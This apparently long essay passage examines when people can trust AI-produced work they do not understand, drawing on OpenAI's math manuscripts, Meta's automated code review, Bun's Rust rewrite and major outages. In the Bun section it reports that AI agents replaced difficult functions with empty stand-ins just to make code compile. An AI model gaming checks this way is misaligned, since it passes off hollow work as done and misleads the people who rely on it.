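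Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, for a slightly different figure. An OpenAI representative said that about half the results had come out without full verification. The company may have counted other checks besides Lean, or the two figures may come from different dates.

Errors were found almost immediately. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae reports that outside experts found the sign error.

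These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. That figure isn't an error rate, because some corrections were minor and nobody has carefully read all the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

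Lean would catch some of these errors but not others. It would reject a step with the wrong sign. If a theorem is false because its author forgot a necessary hypothesis, Lean can't accept any proof of it. But an extra hypothesis can make a hard problem easy, and Lean would accept a proof of the easier theorem, which a careless reader might mistake for a solution to the original problem. Researchers could measure how much Lean helps by having experts examine random samples of results with and without Lean proofs, and counting how often the results in each group fail to solve the stated problem.

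Readers of the unformalized proofs would also benefit from knowing how often the model's purported proofs are wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

Even a correct result may be of little use to the people who care about it most if they can't understand it. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes that a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence that the result is wrong, since ChatGPT could also misjudge a correct proof that it can't follow.

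Other mathematicians were more positive. Infobae reports that Hector Pasten, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas, at Harvard, said their release began a new era.

The share of results without a formal proof may shrink quickly. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent 88 hours on its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17. If formalizing usually takes only about a fifth as long as finding a proof, OpenAI could formalize many more results. Readers would then have much less reason to doubt the proofs, but formalizing them would not help Lee's colleague understand his favorite problem any better.

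### An older debate about proof

Mathematicians and computer scientists argued about proofs that nobody reads long before AI could write them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked the hope that programmers would soon prove their programs correct. They argued that a written proof rarely settles a mathematical question by itself. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to others, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, because errors tend to show up in the process. Proofs about programs, they argued, would never get this scrutiny because they are too long and dull for anyone to want to discuss.

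Proof assistants have since weakened that objection. People can scrutinize a proof assistant's small core program once and then use it to check thousands of proofs that nobody reads. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof for its main parts. Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time looking for mistranslations in those parts and found none, although they did find bugs in the unproven ones.

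De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also pointed out that people's requirements start out informal, so somebody has to turn them into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that this step was done correctly. The mistake in the leap-year theorem is in this step.

In the same year, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof that no person could check was still a proof. He was writing about the theorem that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions have different colors. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and used a computer to check them. Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on a kind of experiment, because they had to believe that the computer had worked properly.

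Thomas Tymoczko imagined Martians who trust a mathematical genius named Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a proof. An appeal to a computer has the same form, so its strength depends on how good the evidence is that the computer is reliable.

Accepting an unformalized manuscript that no expert can follow is close to taking it on authority, because readers have to rely on the model's track record, which they don't know. But anyone who doubts a Lean proof can rerun the checker without trusting OpenAI or its model. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-color theorem that can be checked in the same way, using the proof assistant Coq.

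In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the computer proof of the four-color theorem mostly reflected people's wish to understand why the theorem is true, rather than doubt about the computer. He thought that mathematicians succeed when they improve human understanding, and that proving theorems is one way to do it.

As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of strong results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians soon began to leave the subject. Some thought he would soon solve its remaining problems, and newcomers found his papers hard to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many people joined in. A large release of correct but unreadable proofs could drive people out of a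 field in the same way, although people could also use the results as starting points for simpler proofs.

If Thurston is right, the first premise is false for much of pure mathematics, because a proof that nobody understands has not served its main purpose. The premise can still be true for an engineer who uses a theorem to show that a bridge design is stable, since the engineer needs the theorem to be true and to apply to the bridge.

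### Fast code that its owner cannot explain

The first premise is most convincing for code whose only purpose is to do a known calculation quickly. AI companies need many such routines, called kernels, to do the arithmetic of language models on their chips. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) describes how OpenAI wrote kernels for a chip it designed. Engineers worked closely with the AI on the early ones. Later, a stronger internal version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced fast, working kernels without the company's kernel specialists intervening. Some kernels on the chip are about 3,000 lines long.

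OpenAI uses correctness checks and a sanitizer, a tool that looks for certain errors while a program runs. Shan and colleagues also tested AI models on the chip and confirmed that the models scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as they do on Nvidia chips. A badly wrong kernel would probably have lowered the scores.

This shows that a company can use kernels its specialists didn't write, but not that nobody could explain them. A specialist can know what each part of a kernel is for without having written it. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, stresses that skilled engineers guided the AI throughout the chip project.

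*The Kernel I Wrote Without Knowing CUDA* is a first-person account by someone who couldn't explain the code they submitted. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. The writer had worked in technology for 25 years but had never written a kernel and didn't know how the chip's key instructions worked. They submitted one to FlashInfer, an open-source library that other AI software depends on. It passed all six correctness tests, which compared its results with those of a more precise calculation.

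Two calculations with different precision rarely give identical results, so tests like these have to allow small differences. That allowance can hide a real fault. Suppose a kernel should add up 1,000 products but always leaves out the last one. If every product is 1, the result is 999 instead of 1,000, an error of 0.1%, which a test with a 1% tolerance would accept. If the last product is 500 and the others are 1, the kernel returns 999 instead of 1,499. Someone who knows how the kernel divides up the work would think to test the last product separately.

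The owner of a kernel therefore doesn't need an explanation of each instruction, as long as someone knows what the kernel should calculate, what inputs it will get and where such kernels usually fail. In FlashInfer's case, that person may have to be a maintainer, who receives the new code and has to understand it.

The premise is much weaker for advice and analysis. Suppose an AI system predicts that a shop will lose money next year, and the landlord then offers a lower rent. The owner now needs to know whether the prediction assumed the old rent. If the system gave no reasons, the owner can't tell, even if the prediction was correct when the system made it.

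### When the specification turns out to be wrong

AI can often repair code that nobody understands. To correct the weekdays on the family-history website, an agent can replace the one-line function with the full Gregorian rule and add a test for 1900. Nobody on the team has to read the code, because everyone agrees on what it should do.

Suppose another user enters 29 February 1900 as the birth date of a great-grandmother born in Moscow, and the site rejects it. Russia used the Julian calendar until 1918, so that day existed there. The repaired function correctly follows the Gregorian calendar, and a Lean proof could confirm this for every year. The mistake is in the specification, which uses one calendar for everyone.

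If the team tells an agent to make the site accept the date, the agent might restore the old four-year rule. The site would then accept the Moscow birth, but it would again give the wrong weekdays for American births in January 1900. A better agent would recognize the problem and suggest storing a calendar with each date. But it couldn't tell from the code whether the Russian dates already on the site are Julian, or whether some users converted them before entering them. Someone has to ask the users, decide what a date on the site means and accept that some old records may stay ambiguous.

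Defenders of the argument can reply that people could wait until something like this happens and then ask AI to explain the code. This reply is strong when the code contains the explanation and the team has time to check it. It fails when the missing information was never in the code, as with the reason for Howard's payroll exception, or when the AI has the same misunderstanding as the code's author. In the physics project described earlier, the agent defended its flawed design until a physicist told it which assumption was wrong.

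Sometimes AI won't be available, perhaps because the service is down, its price has risen, or the company isn't allowed to send it confidential data. Even when AI is available and usually right, a system that lasts for years will have some failures that AI can't fix. If an agent repairs 95% of failures and each repair is independent, the chance that it repairs 60 in a row is less than 5%. A team that relies on AI for every repair will therefore probably need a person eventually, and that person will have to start with one of the hardest failures.

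### Answering for work one cannot explain

People may have to answer for work as well as use or change it, and the argument also leaves out this reason for understanding it. In TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'*, Addy Osmani, who now works at Anthropic, says that "a human has to take responsibility" however much AI helped. He describes developers who read one AI answer carefully, skim the next, and eventually can't explain a line when someone asks about it.

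Taking responsibility can mean paying for harm, fixing the work or giving reasons for it. Someone can pay without understanding the work, as insurers often do. Fixing it requires someone who can find the fault, but that doesn't have to be the person who pays.

Giving reasons is harder, but reasons for trusting the work are sometimes enough. A hospital director who doesn't know how a scanner turns measurements into an image can still answer for buying it by showing how the hospital tested it, who maintains it and what doctors do when an image looks wrong. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the results it published in August, while stating that AI generated the mathematical arguments. Those results have Lean proofs, so OpenAI can support this with a check that critics can repeat. For a manuscript without a formal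 proof, taking responsibility would mean little more than agreeing to withdraw the work if someone else found a mistake.

A person who has the right to challenge a decision needs more than reasons to trust it. Someone who loses a welfare payment needs to know which rule the agency applied and which facts it relied on, because one of them may be wrong. If an official can say only that the software passed its tests, the person has nothing specific to dispute. The official therefore has to understand the decision, though not necessarily the program.

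The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were at fault because they had no good reason to trust ChatGPT's citations and kept defending them after others had raised doubts. They could not have explained how ChatGPT produced the citations, but nobody expected them to.

### Where trust is enough

Trust is warranted when people know what a check covers, have good evidence that it works, and can handle what it leaves out. The table shows what this requires in several of these cases.

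| Use | What someone has to understand | What people can take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel for an AI chip | The calculation, its likely inputs and the precision it needs | The individual instructions, after suitable tests |
| A theorem that an engineer applies | The statement and whether it fits the case | A proof that Lean has checked |
| A proof meant to advance mathematics | Why the theorem is true | Long routine calculations |
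| Dates on a family-history website | Which calendar each record uses | The code that applies the rules, after suitable tests |
| A decision to stop a welfare payment | The rule and the facts behind the decision | The rest of the software |

The owner or user of a piece of work can leave understanding it to someone else. An engineer can rely on a mathematician's reading of a theorem, and a small company can pay a specialist to choose the tests for its kernels. But if everyone assumes that somebody else has compared the formal statement with the real problem, even a valid proof may be about a different problem.

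## Where unchecked or poorly understood work is acceptable and where it is costly

People save time when they trust work they don't understand, and more time if they also skip checking it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much effort a check takes, how often the work is wrong, and how much harm a mistake would do.

### When a check pays

On average, a check pays for itself when

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance the check catches it × loss avoided by catching it

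Suppose 5% of a team's AI-written changes contain an error, review catches 60% of those errors, and each review costs $100. Reviewing 100 changes costs $10,000 and catches three errors on average, so it pays only if catching an error saves more than about $3,300. The team would lose money reviewing changes whose errors cost $500 each, but would save a lot reviewing changes whose errors cost $50,000 each.

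Catching an error before release saves less than the full loss, because somebody still has to fix it. If an error costs $4,000 after release and $1,000 to fix beforehand, the review saves $3,000, which is just too little to justify it here. If a check often rejects good work, its total cost also includes the time people spend on faults that don't exist.

A second review is harder to justify than the first. About 2% of the changes that pass the first review still contain an error. If the second reviewer catches 60% of those, the break-even loss rises to about $8,100, and it rises further if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of error. Automatic tests cost much less to run. A test run that costs ten cents and catches as many errors as the $100 review breaks even at a loss of about $3.

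The rule compares averages, so it understates the value of a check when one failure could ruin the company or kill someone. Few teams know their error and catch rates, but they can estimate the catch rate by planting faults. They can still use the rule with rough numbers because losses vary far more between kinds of work than error rates do.

### When understanding pays

The matching rule for understanding is

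hours spent now < expected number of later repairs and changes × hours saved on each

If a developer needs three hours to learn how an agent's date code works, and this saves an hour and a half on each later change, learning it saves time overall only if more than two of those changes need a person. If agents can make nine out of ten changes without help, the developer should expect to use the knowledge for only one change in ten. The developer may also leave or forget the code before needing that knowledge.

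Nobody has measured how many hours people save on large programs by understanding the code. In the Java experiment described earlier, which used tiny programs, people found faults in their own code half a minute sooner than in AI-assisted code. But one programmer wrote that a ten-minute repair can take four hours when nobody understands the system. A single repair like that would justify almost four hours of studying the system beforehand.

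An hour saved during an outage can be worth more than an hour spent studying the code beforehand. If a company loses $10,000 for every hour its service is down, understanding the code well enough to shorten one outage by two hours saves $20,000, enough to pay for 200 hours of study at $100 an hour. When repairs can wait, it is often cheaper to learn how the code works only after it breaks, because much of it may never need a repair.

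### What makes a mistake expensive

For a fault that keeps causing harm until someone removes it, the loss is roughly

people affected per day × loss per person × days until someone notices and undoes it + damage nobody can undo

Suppose a shop's website gives 200 customers a day the wrong delivery date, and each case costs the shop $2 in complaints. The loss is $400 if someone fixes the fault after a day and $36,000 if it takes 90 days. A team can therefore reduce the loss without making fewer errors, for example by keeping the old version ready to restore or by watching for complaints. It can also limit the harm from faults that show up quickly by releasing a change to 1% of users first, a step the Azure engineers skipped on leap day in 2012.

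Both rules depend on how long the code will be used. A program that runs for ten years will receive more unusual inputs than one that runs for a week, and people will have to change it more often.

An attacker can make a rare fault much more likely to cause harm. Suppose one input in ten million triggers a fault. On a website that receives 10,000 inputs a day, this would happen by accident about once every three years, but an attacker who finds that input can send it at will. A long record of trouble-free use is therefore weak evidence that a program is secure.

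A team that bears the losses from its own mistakes has a reason to estimate those losses honestly. If the losses fall on customers, a check can be worth far more to everyone combined than to the team deciding whether to do it.

The table compares four typical pieces of work on these points.

| | Throwaway chart | Internal tool | Payment system | Drug dose calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people undo a mistake? | Yes | Usually | Partly, with refunds | Often not |
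| Whom does it reach? | One meeting | One department | Every customer | Every patient who gets the dose |
| How soon does it show? | Perhaps never | Often within days | At once or after months | Sometimes only after harm |
| How long will the work live? | A day | Months or years | Many years | Years |
| Will someone look for faults to exploit? | No | Rarely | Constantly | Rarely |
| Who bears the loss? | The author and colleagues | The employer | Customers and the company | Patients |

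At the error and catch rates above, if a mistake in the chart would cost $100, checking it is worth $3, or about two minutes of a well-paid employee's time. Nobody needs to understand the code that drew it. But if people at the meeting use the chart to decide whether to close a shop, a mistake would cost as much as wrongly closing the shop, even if someone deletes the file the same day.

An internal tool, such as one that sorts vacation requests, can often go into use after a few tests, because the people who use it know what the results should look like and can report wrong ones to its author. But people may later start using the tool for other work. If the payroll department uses it to calculate pay, for example, the earlier decision to skip a careful review no longer makes sense.

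Suppose a fault in a payment system overcharges 50 customers a day, each refund costs the company $30, and nobody notices for 60 days. The loss is $90,000. If reviewing a change lowers the chance of such a fault by 3 percentage points, the company can justify spending up to $2,700 on that review. Somebody also needs to understand the system well enough to repair it under pressure.

If a dose calculation expects a weight in kilograms but receives it in pounds, the patient gets more than twice the intended dose. The code may be only one line long, and a reader could fully understand it without knowing which unit the hospital's records use. Someone who knows how the hospital prescribes the drug has to check the formula, the units and the limits, and the software should refuse doses outside those limits. Weighing the average harm from errors can help the hospital choose between checks, but a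 low average doesn't justify accepting a 5% chance of a dangerous dose.

### Low-risk changes at Meta

Meta already skips human review for some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, the company's system for deciding whether a change can go in without waiting for a reviewer. Meta had a growing review backlog. Changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

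Each change has to pass several filters. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, including code covered by financial reporting law. For one of Meta's agents, RADAR also accepts a type of task only if its changes caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them.

A machine-learning model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. A threshold of 25 lets through only the safest quarter. Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and approves it only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. For changes by people, the default threshold is stricter and lets through only the safest 5%. Approved changes from agents and other automatic tools wait for a set time before they go in, so a person can stop them. One class of purely mechanical edits skips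 the risk score and the AI reviewer because engineers have approved the rule that produces them.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the production incident rate. Experts also looked at each incident, and Adams and colleagues seem to mean that these experts judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

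These results show that a large company can skip many human reviews without an obvious disaster. RADAR handles the changes that were least likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show that it reviews better than a person. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, whoever reviewed them.

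The rates also use all reviewed changes as the denominator, including those RADAR didn't merge. If none of the unmerged changes went into use, the revert rate for merged changes would be about half that of other changes rather than a third, and the incident rate would be about 1/31 of theirs rather than 1/50. The paper gives no absolute rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much money human review of these changes would have saved. Suppose one in a thousand changes contains an error. A $100 review that catches 60% of errors would then break even if errors cost an average of about $167,000 each.

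Meta later loosened the threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so we can't tell how much it rose. They report no loss of safety, but their revert and incident figures combine changes from before and after the threshold was loosened, which could hide an increase. For example, if 400,000 earlier changes caused four incidents and 135,000 later ones also caused four, the incident rate would have roughly tripled, but the combined rate would still look very low.

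Even separate figures would be hard to interpret, because Meta was also changing its AI models, its rules and the kinds of work it sent through RADAR. A fairer test would be to send a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers, then compare outcomes between that sample and the rest.

Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took over three times as long. They report that median review time fell by 35%.

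Review also spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues, and skipping it loses that benefit. Adams and colleagues think skipping it is currently worthwhile because the changes RADAR handles differ from those that people usually review, but that this may not remain true as RADAR handles more changes.

### Bun's million new lines

Bun's rewrite in Rust was much larger than the changes RADAR approves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator describes how he decided to merge a million lines of code that no person had fully read. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the AI model he used, so he had an interest in the project's success.

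Bun already had an unusually strong test suite. Its tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons. Bun reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and Sumner checked that they were running. Before the rewrite, the team had also used software that ran generated programs around the clock to look for crashes.

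Two AI reviewers examined every line of the first translation. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and they were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner checked whether the reviewers were finding real differences and read many of the Zig and Rust files side by side. He corrected the process when it went wrong, such as when the agents took an instruction to make the code compile as permission to replace difficult functions with empty stand-ins.

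The tests still missed some faults. By 8 July 2026, Bun's team had found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked before a change but not after it). Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. For example, Bun's Zig code had a check that also added a file to a list. Rust removes the equivalent check from the version of a program that users receive, so that version no longer added the file, although the version developers use to find faults still did.

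Another fault came from a temporary value that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a million lines, and by then the new version had also fixed 128 bugs from the old one. But these are only the regressions people had found, and Bun had not yet fully released the Rust version. Anthropic's Claude Code had been using it since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased version's number in his copy of Claude Code. This confirms that people were using the new code but doesn't show how reliable it was.

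The decision to merge looks reasonable under the rule for checks. Reading the whole change would have taken one person more than a year and cost about $250,000 at $100 an hour. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Users could stay on the old version while others tried the new one, so most mistakes were reversible. The risk was still larger than for an ordinary project, because Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month.

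The translation also preserved much of the team's understanding. Sumner had the agents keep the old code's structure, and he says anyone who understands the Zig version can understand the Rust one. That is more plausible for a close translation than for a new program, but nobody tested it.

Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a rewrite like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on AI. Most old business programs lack at least the test suite. If agents rewrote Howard's payroll system, they could reproduce every result in the tests and still lose an exception that no test covers.

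### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report about an internal document for a meeting on the outages. The document's first version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting.

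The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes more of the document, which described incidents with a "high blast radius" and uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to the article, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon denies introducing new approval rules and says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly one.

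The two accounts conflict directly on the approval rule, but otherwise they conflict less than they seem to. The document described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's denial concerns the incidents discussed at one meeting. A change can also be "AI-assisted" when an engineer asks AI for advice but writes the code alone. Without Amazon's full incident records, outsiders can't tell how often AI contributed, and even those records would need a comparison with changes made without AI.

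By Amazon's account, no AI-written code was involved, so reviewing such code would not have caught this mistake. Someone would have had to notice that the wiki was out of date. Amazon also says that its systems let one engineer's error spread further than it should have. Limiting how far any single change can reach would reduce the damage from bad advice, whether it came from AI, a wiki or a colleague.

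Amazon disputes an employee's account of events at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The employee, quoted by The Stack, said engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that there had been two small but "entirely foreseeable" outages. Amazon acknowledges one event, which it attributes to misconfigured access rights, and denies that the second affected AWS. It then required a colleague's review for access to systems in use. Amazon evidently decided that a human check was worth the effort, at least for that kind of access.

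### A fault that stayed hidden for months

A fault can also stay hidden for months without AI involvement, at least according to Microsoft. On 12 November 2026, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services failed around the world. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that Exchange Online, which handles email, was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Some British hospitals canceled operations.

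The cause was a fix for the servers that direct traffic to these services. As ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains, Microsoft released it gradually in July and saw no problems for more than three months. The fault appeared only under loads where many tasks waited for the same resource. It was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker machines.

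Fifteen hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the servers that also handled email. About 14% of their capacity was already out of service. As servers failed, their traffic moved to others and overloaded those too. In North America, more than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

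The gradual release didn't reveal the fault because it had no visible effect while the load was normal. The delay also made the fault harder to undo. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change couldn't quickly remove one that was several months old. Engineers had to build a new update, and each server needed two restarts.

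Microsoft says that AI agents did not cause the outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). El Cronista adds that Microsoft's later post-incident report ruled out the use of AI tools. Neither article identifies who wrote the July fix. One outage can't show whether human-written or AI-written changes contain more hidden faults, but this one shows that three months without incident are weak evidence of how a program will behave under a load it hasn't handled before.

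The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the total loss at about $7 billion. A $1 million test with a 50% chance of exposing the fault would pay for itself if the chance of such a costly outage were above 0.03%. In July, however, Microsoft could not know which of many possible tests it would need. Much of the loss also fell on hospitals, courts and other companies, which had no say in how Microsoft tested the fix.

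### Why companies release unchecked work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect companies to leave more and more work unchecked. In their model, producing work gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while checking remains limited by human time and experience. As a result, AI can cheaply do a growing range of work that people can't afford to check. Companies profit from releasing this work unchecked, while others bear part of the harm.

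A check is worth doing if it costs less than the average loss it avoids, regardless of what the work cost to make. A $100 check that avoids an average loss of $150 is worth doing whether the work cost $1,000 or $10. But when people produce ten times as much, reviewers run short of time, which makes each check more expensive. Cheaper production also makes many small jobs profitable that earn too little to cover the cost of a check.

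Suppose a company uses AI to make a piece of work for $10 and earns $80 from it. The work has a 5% chance of containing an error, which would cost the company $400 and its customers $2,000. A check costs $100 and catches 60% of errors.

| | Average gain to the company | Average gain to the company and its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Don't make it | $0 | $0 |
| Release it unchecked | $50 | −$50 |
| Check it first | −$38 | −$78 |

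The company does best by releasing the work unchecked, although society as a whole would be better off without it. A competitor that refused to release unchecked work would lose the $50. If the work had cost $1,000 to make, nobody would have made it.

The result changes if AI makes fewer mistakes. With a 1% chance of an error, releasing the work unchecked gives the company and its customers a combined gain of $46, and checking it would be a waste. Whether the problem grows therefore depends on how quickly error rates fall compared with how quickly companies move AI to work where errors cost more.

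Catalini and colleagues may also underestimate how much less human time checking could take. Lean checks proofs that nobody reads, Bun reused its old tests, and Meta's filters handle thousands of changes a day. People still need to state what the work should do, but one statement can cover many pieces of work. Catalini and colleagues reply to part of this objection by warning that AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the AI that produced the work. Nobody has measured how much these blind spots overlap in ordinary company work, so it is hard to say how much human time automatic review can replace.

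They also worry that companies will run short of people who can check AI's work, because beginners used to learn by doing the routine tasks that AI now does. The Trio experiment partly supports this, since people who used AI learned less about the library. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and companies could still give beginners practice work.

At the company that doubled its output, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as production rose, which does match one prediction. The company's record doesn't show whether the skipped reviews would have been worth doing.

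### Why an employee may check too little

Employees may not check AI's work even when their company wants them to. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who decides whether to give a task to AI and how hard to check the result. If the employee finds an error, they redo the task by hand. The employee weighs the rewards for success and the penalty for failure against their own effort. The employer gains more than the employee from success, loses more from failure, and gives less weight to the employee's effort.

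The part of the model that decides how much to check is

(1 − p_a) × (B × p_w − C_w) × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here p_a and p_w are the chances that the AI and the employee do the task correctly, and B is the difference to the employee between success and failure. C_w is the effort of doing the task by hand, φ(s) is the chance that checking with effort s catches an error, and C_v(s) is the cost of that checking. This is the earlier rule for checks, except that catching an error is worth less if redoing the task takes effort and may fail too.

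The table uses the paper's example settings, in which the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the employee 75%. It shows an employee who works slowly and spots errors poorly (α and β are both 0.2 in the paper), so even full checking catches only 29% of errors. The scores are in arbitrary units.

| | Task succeeds | Employee's score | Employer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| AI, no checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
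| AI, full checking | 72.5% | 2.75 | 6.4 |

The employee does best by passing on the AI's work unchecked, because they would do all the checking but get only part of the benefit. This is the worst result for the employer, and it happens even though the employee is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI.

An employee who is much better at spotting errors (α = 1) would choose to check, because each minute of checking finds more of them. The task would then succeed about 79% of the time, and the employer's score would rise to 8.1. The same AI tool can therefore make one employee more valuable and another less. Behavior can also change suddenly with small differences in skill, because in this model an employee gives the AI either every such task or none, unless the two options are equally good.

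The employer could pay more for success or punish failure more, but to make the employee in the table check fully, it would have to raise the difference in payoff between success and failure from 14 to 24. Training the employee to spot errors might be cheaper. Huang and colleagues warn that neither remedy always works, because people who get better at checking may also hand over tasks they should have done themselves.

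This result is bleak partly because the AI in the example is less reliable than the employee. If the AI succeeded 85% of the time, the employer would gain even from unchecked AI work (a score of 10.1, compared with 6.3 by hand). The employer and employee would still disagree about checking, since full checking would raise the employer's score by another 0.5 and lower the employee's by 0.7. Another reason is that the basic model covers only one task at a time, so it leaves out an employee's wish to keep a good reputation.

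Other assumptions in the basic model are too optimistic. It assumes that the employee knows how reliable the AI is, but METR's developers didn't even know whether AI had made them faster. It also assumes that a person who redoes a task does so independently of the AI's answer, but someone who has just read a convincing wrong answer may repeat part of it. And when an employer requires a recorded approval for each piece of work, reviewers with little attention to spare may approve the work without checking it.

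### Who pays when unchecked work causes harm

Liability can make a company count losses it would otherwise ignore. In the example of the $10 piece of work, suppose customers could always recover their $2,000. The company's average gain from releasing the work unchecked would fall from $50 to −$50, so it would stop. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules for this reason.

In practice, customers may not notice the harm, may be unable to trace it to one fault, or may have signed a contract that limits their claims. If only a quarter recovered their losses, the company would still gain $25 on average and would keep releasing the work. Liability also works poorly against a company that would go bankrupt before paying. Insurance can help with that, and an insurer has a reason to ask what the company checks before setting a price.

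The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will extend liability for software by counting it, including AI systems, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. The rules cover death, injury, and damage to private property and data. They exempt free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

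A patient harmed by faulty dosing software could therefore make a claim under the directive whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The directive doesn't cover claims by companies or purely financial losses, so a company that lost sales during the Microsoft outage would have to rely on its contract or other national law. The new rules may change little for internal tools or business payment systems.

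The directive may also make it more valuable for makers to understand their software. A court can order a maker to disclose evidence. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove a defect, the court can presume one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The maker can then try to disprove the defect. This will be easier for a maker that knows how its software calculated a dose and kept records of its tests than for one that can say only that an agent wrote the code and the tests passed.

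A company's liability doesn't automatically change what its employees do. The employee in Huang and colleagues' model would still skip the check unless the employer gave them time for it or a stake in the result. Courts that fine lawyers for invented citations make the person who could have checked bear part of the loss. An ordinary employee rarely faces such a fine, so the employer has to pay for the checking time and make sure employees use it.
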